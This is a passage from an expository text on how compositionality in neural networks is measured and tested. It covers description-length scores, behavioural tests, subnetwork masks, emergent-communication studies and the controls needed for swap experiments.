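The bar in K(Z | W) means "given", so K(Z | W) is the length of the program for someone who already has the sentences. Suppose the sentences and their probabilities take 900 bits, f takes 100 and the corrections take 200. Then C is 1,200/300 = 4. If f were a lookup table of 8,900 bits, C would be 10,000/9,100, or about 1.1. Such tables grow quickly. With ten words and sentences of three words, a table needs 1,000 entries, while a function that joins word vectors needs only ten entries.

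Context effects lower the score only by as much as they lengthen f. In a second version of the definition, the researcher supplies the parts, such as colour and shape. On a large set of objects, the mixed code should then score almost as well as the plain one, because its two formulas are short. With only nine objects, a table of the messages could be as short as the formulas, so the definition would not distinguish a rule from a list.

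Many of the messaging systems with low reconstruction error in Andreas's experiments were trivial, such as a sender that always sends the same message. A constant message is easy to rebuild from parts, but Elmoznino and colleagues' definition gives it a low score because the numerator increases with variety.

Elmoznino and colleagues compared C with topographic similarity on artificial representations whose programs they knew. Both scores fell when pairs or longer groups of words had their own vectors. But when sentences became longer and the vectors stayed the same size, C rose and topographic similarity fell. They consider C correct here because longer sentences have more parts, but this is partly a judgement about what "compositional" should mean. Finding the shortest program is intractable in practice, and they leave a general method of estimating C to future work. A high score would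 describe only the activations, not whether later layers respond to each part separately.

### Five tests of behaviour

Hupkes and colleagues divide compositional behaviour into five abilities and test each one through a model's outputs.

| Test | Question | Relevance to internal units |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Can the model handle new combinations of familiar parts? | Indirect, since success does not locate any parts |
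| Productivity | Can it handle longer inputs than in training? | Indirect, for the same reason |
| Substitutivity | Does replacing a word with a synonym leave the output unchanged? | Indirect, but it suggests a swap test |
| Localism | Is the output the same if the model processes the parts separately first? | The most direct, because the experimenter changes what surrounds a part |
| Overgeneralisation | Does the model apply a rule to exceptions during training? | Evidence of a rule, but not of where it is |

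Sinha and colleagues illustrate substitutivity with a translation that should not change when "doughnut" replaces "donut". The equivalent test for internal units is to find two that have the same effect in one context and check whether exchanging them in other contexts leaves the output unchanged. The values 1 and 2 for unit B in the hand-worked decoder would fail this test.

A model overgeneralises when it applies a regular rule to an exception, as a child does when saying "goed" instead of "went". If the training data contain only the exception, a model that briefly gives the regular answer cannot have copied it. One could test an image generator by pairing the caption "red cone" only with images of blue cones, then checking whether it draws red cones early in training.

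### Looking for a subnetwork

A network can have separate parts and still give wrong answers. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, give the example of a system that represents colour and shape separately but calls a blue circle red because it assigns blue a very low probability. They therefore looked for parts in a network's weights.

In one task, a network sees four images and has to find the one that breaks a rule. In the other three, one shape is inside another and touches it. After training, Lepori and colleagues froze the weights θ and learned a mask m that keeps some of them and sets the rest to zero, leaving the subnetwork θ ⊙ m. They kept as few weights as they could while still letting the subnetwork detect "inside". If the network handles "inside" and "touching" separately, this subnetwork should do well when the answer depends on "inside" and badly when it depends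 on "touching". Removing it from the full network should have the opposite effect.

This pattern appeared in many cases, in image networks and in a small language model, though often only partly. In one image task, detecting whether shapes were touching depended on a small separable subnetwork, while detecting the number of shapes depended on weights spread more widely. Language models pretrained on general text had more consistently separable parts than models trained from scratch, but similar pretraining did not help the image networks.

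Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, so a search can find a working subnetwork that the original network never used as a part. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the search in networks with random weights. All but three of the image results differed significantly from this control.

The test does not show that a part works in new combinations. Lepori and colleagues leave open how separable subnetworks relate to success on new combinations. They cite research by Csordás and colleagues in which a subnetwork for one portion of a dataset often failed on another.

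### Do high scores predict success?

Chaabouni and colleagues trained many pairs of senders and receivers on objects with two to four attributes and withheld 10% of the combinations. They calculated topographic similarity, positional disentanglement and a similar measure that ignores the order of symbols. The measures correlated only weakly with each other (0.08 to 0.38). At least one measure correlated significantly with accuracy on the withheld combinations in only 4 of 141 settings.

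That is about what chance would produce, since three tests per setting at a threshold of 1% should give roughly four false positives in total. But most settings had only ten runs, so a rank correlation had to reach about 0.8 to pass the threshold, and the experiment would miss many moderate relationships. Accuracy was also close to 100% in the larger settings, which left little variation to explain.

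The individual cases are stronger evidence. In one setting, codes with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations had positional disentanglement scores anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72, so a code does not need a high score to generalize well. A high score may still be a good sign. Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement, 90% reached at least 80% accuracy, compared with 11% of those that scored above 0.5 on topographic similarity. But these percentages combine settings of different sizes, and size alone strongly predicted accuracy.

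One of the successful codes shows that a unit can matter even if it has almost no effect when tested alone. Its messages used three symbols for two attributes. Chaabouni and colleagues kept some symbols in place and exchanged the others between messages. The receiver identified the first attribute in 89% of cases from the third symbol alone and in 1% from the first symbol alone. With both, it reached 100%, because the first symbol resolved the ambiguities that the third left.

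Other studies found a relationship, but not always the same one. In Andreas's experiments with 100 pairs of networks, codes with lower reconstruction error lost less accuracy on new combinations but did worse overall, partly because of the trivial codes. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) used hand-written codes and found that a mixed code can be at least as easy to learn as a plain one, depending on the task. *Searching for Structure* (2024), which used language models as senders and receivers, found a correlation of 0.735 between topographic similarity and success on new objects, although on average only 62% of the signals in the final test were distinct.

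*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Regularity correlated strongly with success early in training, but the correlation disappeared once the codes were regular enough to work reliably. Tests on finished networks may therefore miss a relationship that existed during training. A code can also follow rules and still vary, as a language with synonyms does, but the usual measures treat this variation as irregularity.

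A network can also succeed on new combinations without having the parts a researcher expects. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, built a network that copies whole rows and columns of a picture. It moved objects correctly in every withheld combination of shape, colour and direction, but it failed to rotate them. Its copying layer had no separate representation of the object. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that success on new combinations is not enough to show composition. One could reply that shifting the whole picture is also a reusable rule, and that the network lacks only one kind of part.

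### When a withheld combination is not new

All these comparisons assume that the withheld combinations are new. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) shows how easily this assumption fails. A speaker network sees examples of a transformation applied to small coloured grids and sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. A second network, the executor, receives only these symbols and a new grid, and has to apply the transformation. Each transformation consists of one to three operations applied in order, drawn from thirty basic ones such as rotating the grid, recolouring cells or letting everything fall to one side.

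Capone withheld 212 pairs and 300 triples of operations, then compared what each one does with everything the networks had learned to do in training. Only 6 pairs and 100 triples were new. Some of the others were the same transformation under another name, since two quarter turns make a half turn, and recolouring before a rotation gives the same result as recolouring after it. A withheld pair could also match a training triple whose last step did nothing. In addition, training varied the examples by rotating or reflecting the grids and exchanging colours. In symbols, training on a rule P also trained

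s T P T⁻¹ s⁻¹

where T is a rotation or reflection and s is an exchange of colours. A rule that lets everything fall down and turns red cells blue, for example, also trains one that slides everything left and turns green cells yellow. Capone checked for equivalence on 19 specially designed grids and 2,000 random ones, which is strong evidence but not proof.

The same problem can affect image generators. If a generator is trained on images of a torus to the left of a cone and on their mirror images, then a cone to the left of a torus is not a new arrangement.

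On the 100 new triples, the networks produced a completely correct grid in 15.8% of cases when the speaker learned only from the executor's success, and in 19.1% when it also received the executor's error signal. Sending unrestricted vectors instead of symbols gave 19.2%, so limiting the messages to eight symbols barely reduced accuracy. Copying the input grid would give 0%.

To check whether the messages carried the rule, Capone trained new executors on a trained speaker's messages. They solved 11% to 15% of the new triples, but only 0.4% when Capone shuffled the messages between examples. So the messages contain information that a new learner can use, but this does not show that individual symbols compose. Topographic similarity was low, and positional disentanglement was close to zero. A pair's message contained the message for one of its operations in only 2% to 4% of cases, compared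 with about 1% by chance. Nobody has a rule that predicts the message for a new triple from the messages for its parts.

### Controls for a recombination test

A swap experiment needs further controls, because a result can look like composition for several other reasons. Replacing any part of a network's state may change the output, so a test should include random swaps that replace the same number of parts and move the internal state equally far. In the voice test with LATTE, only the gap of about 22 points between the five most important slots and five random ones shows that the choice of slots matters.

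Searching for the units with the largest effects can overstate those effects. Suppose 100 channels have no effect and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. The best of them will still appear to have an effect of about 2.5. Testing the selected channels on new images removes this bias. To find out whether a network's units generally compose, a researcher also has to test units chosen at random and report how many behave as expected.

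The output also needs an independent judge, which the door experiments lacked. The judge should have no role in selecting the units or training the generator, should not be told which outputs came from the random swaps, and should report damaged outputs separately.

Finally, the experimenter should write down the prediction before the intervention, including the rule for combining the units and any expected context effects. "The door will match the building" is too vague, because almost any plausible door would satisfy it. The prediction also has to do better than a simple alternative, such as the unit's average effect or the sum of the separate effects. One possible score is

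skill = 1 − (error of the rule) / (error of the simple prediction)

If the rule has an average squared error of 2 and the simple prediction has an average squared error of 8, the skill is 0.75. A score of zero means the rule is no more accurate than the simple prediction. As with reconstruction error, a baseline from randomly assigned parts is also useful. Some representations are easier to fit than others, which is why *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) uses such a baseline.

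The tokenizer CompTok transferred a zebra's stripes to a dog. To test whether specific token positions carry texture, a researcher could use one set of image pairs to find those positions, then write down the prediction that copying them transfers the texture and leaves the outline unchanged. The test pairs would have to come from images outside CompTok's training set, because it trained on mixtures of tokens and might already have seen similar mixtures. People who did not know which positions the researcher had copied would then compare the results with those of equally large random swaps. If random positions transferred the stripes just as often, the chosen positions would not be texture units.
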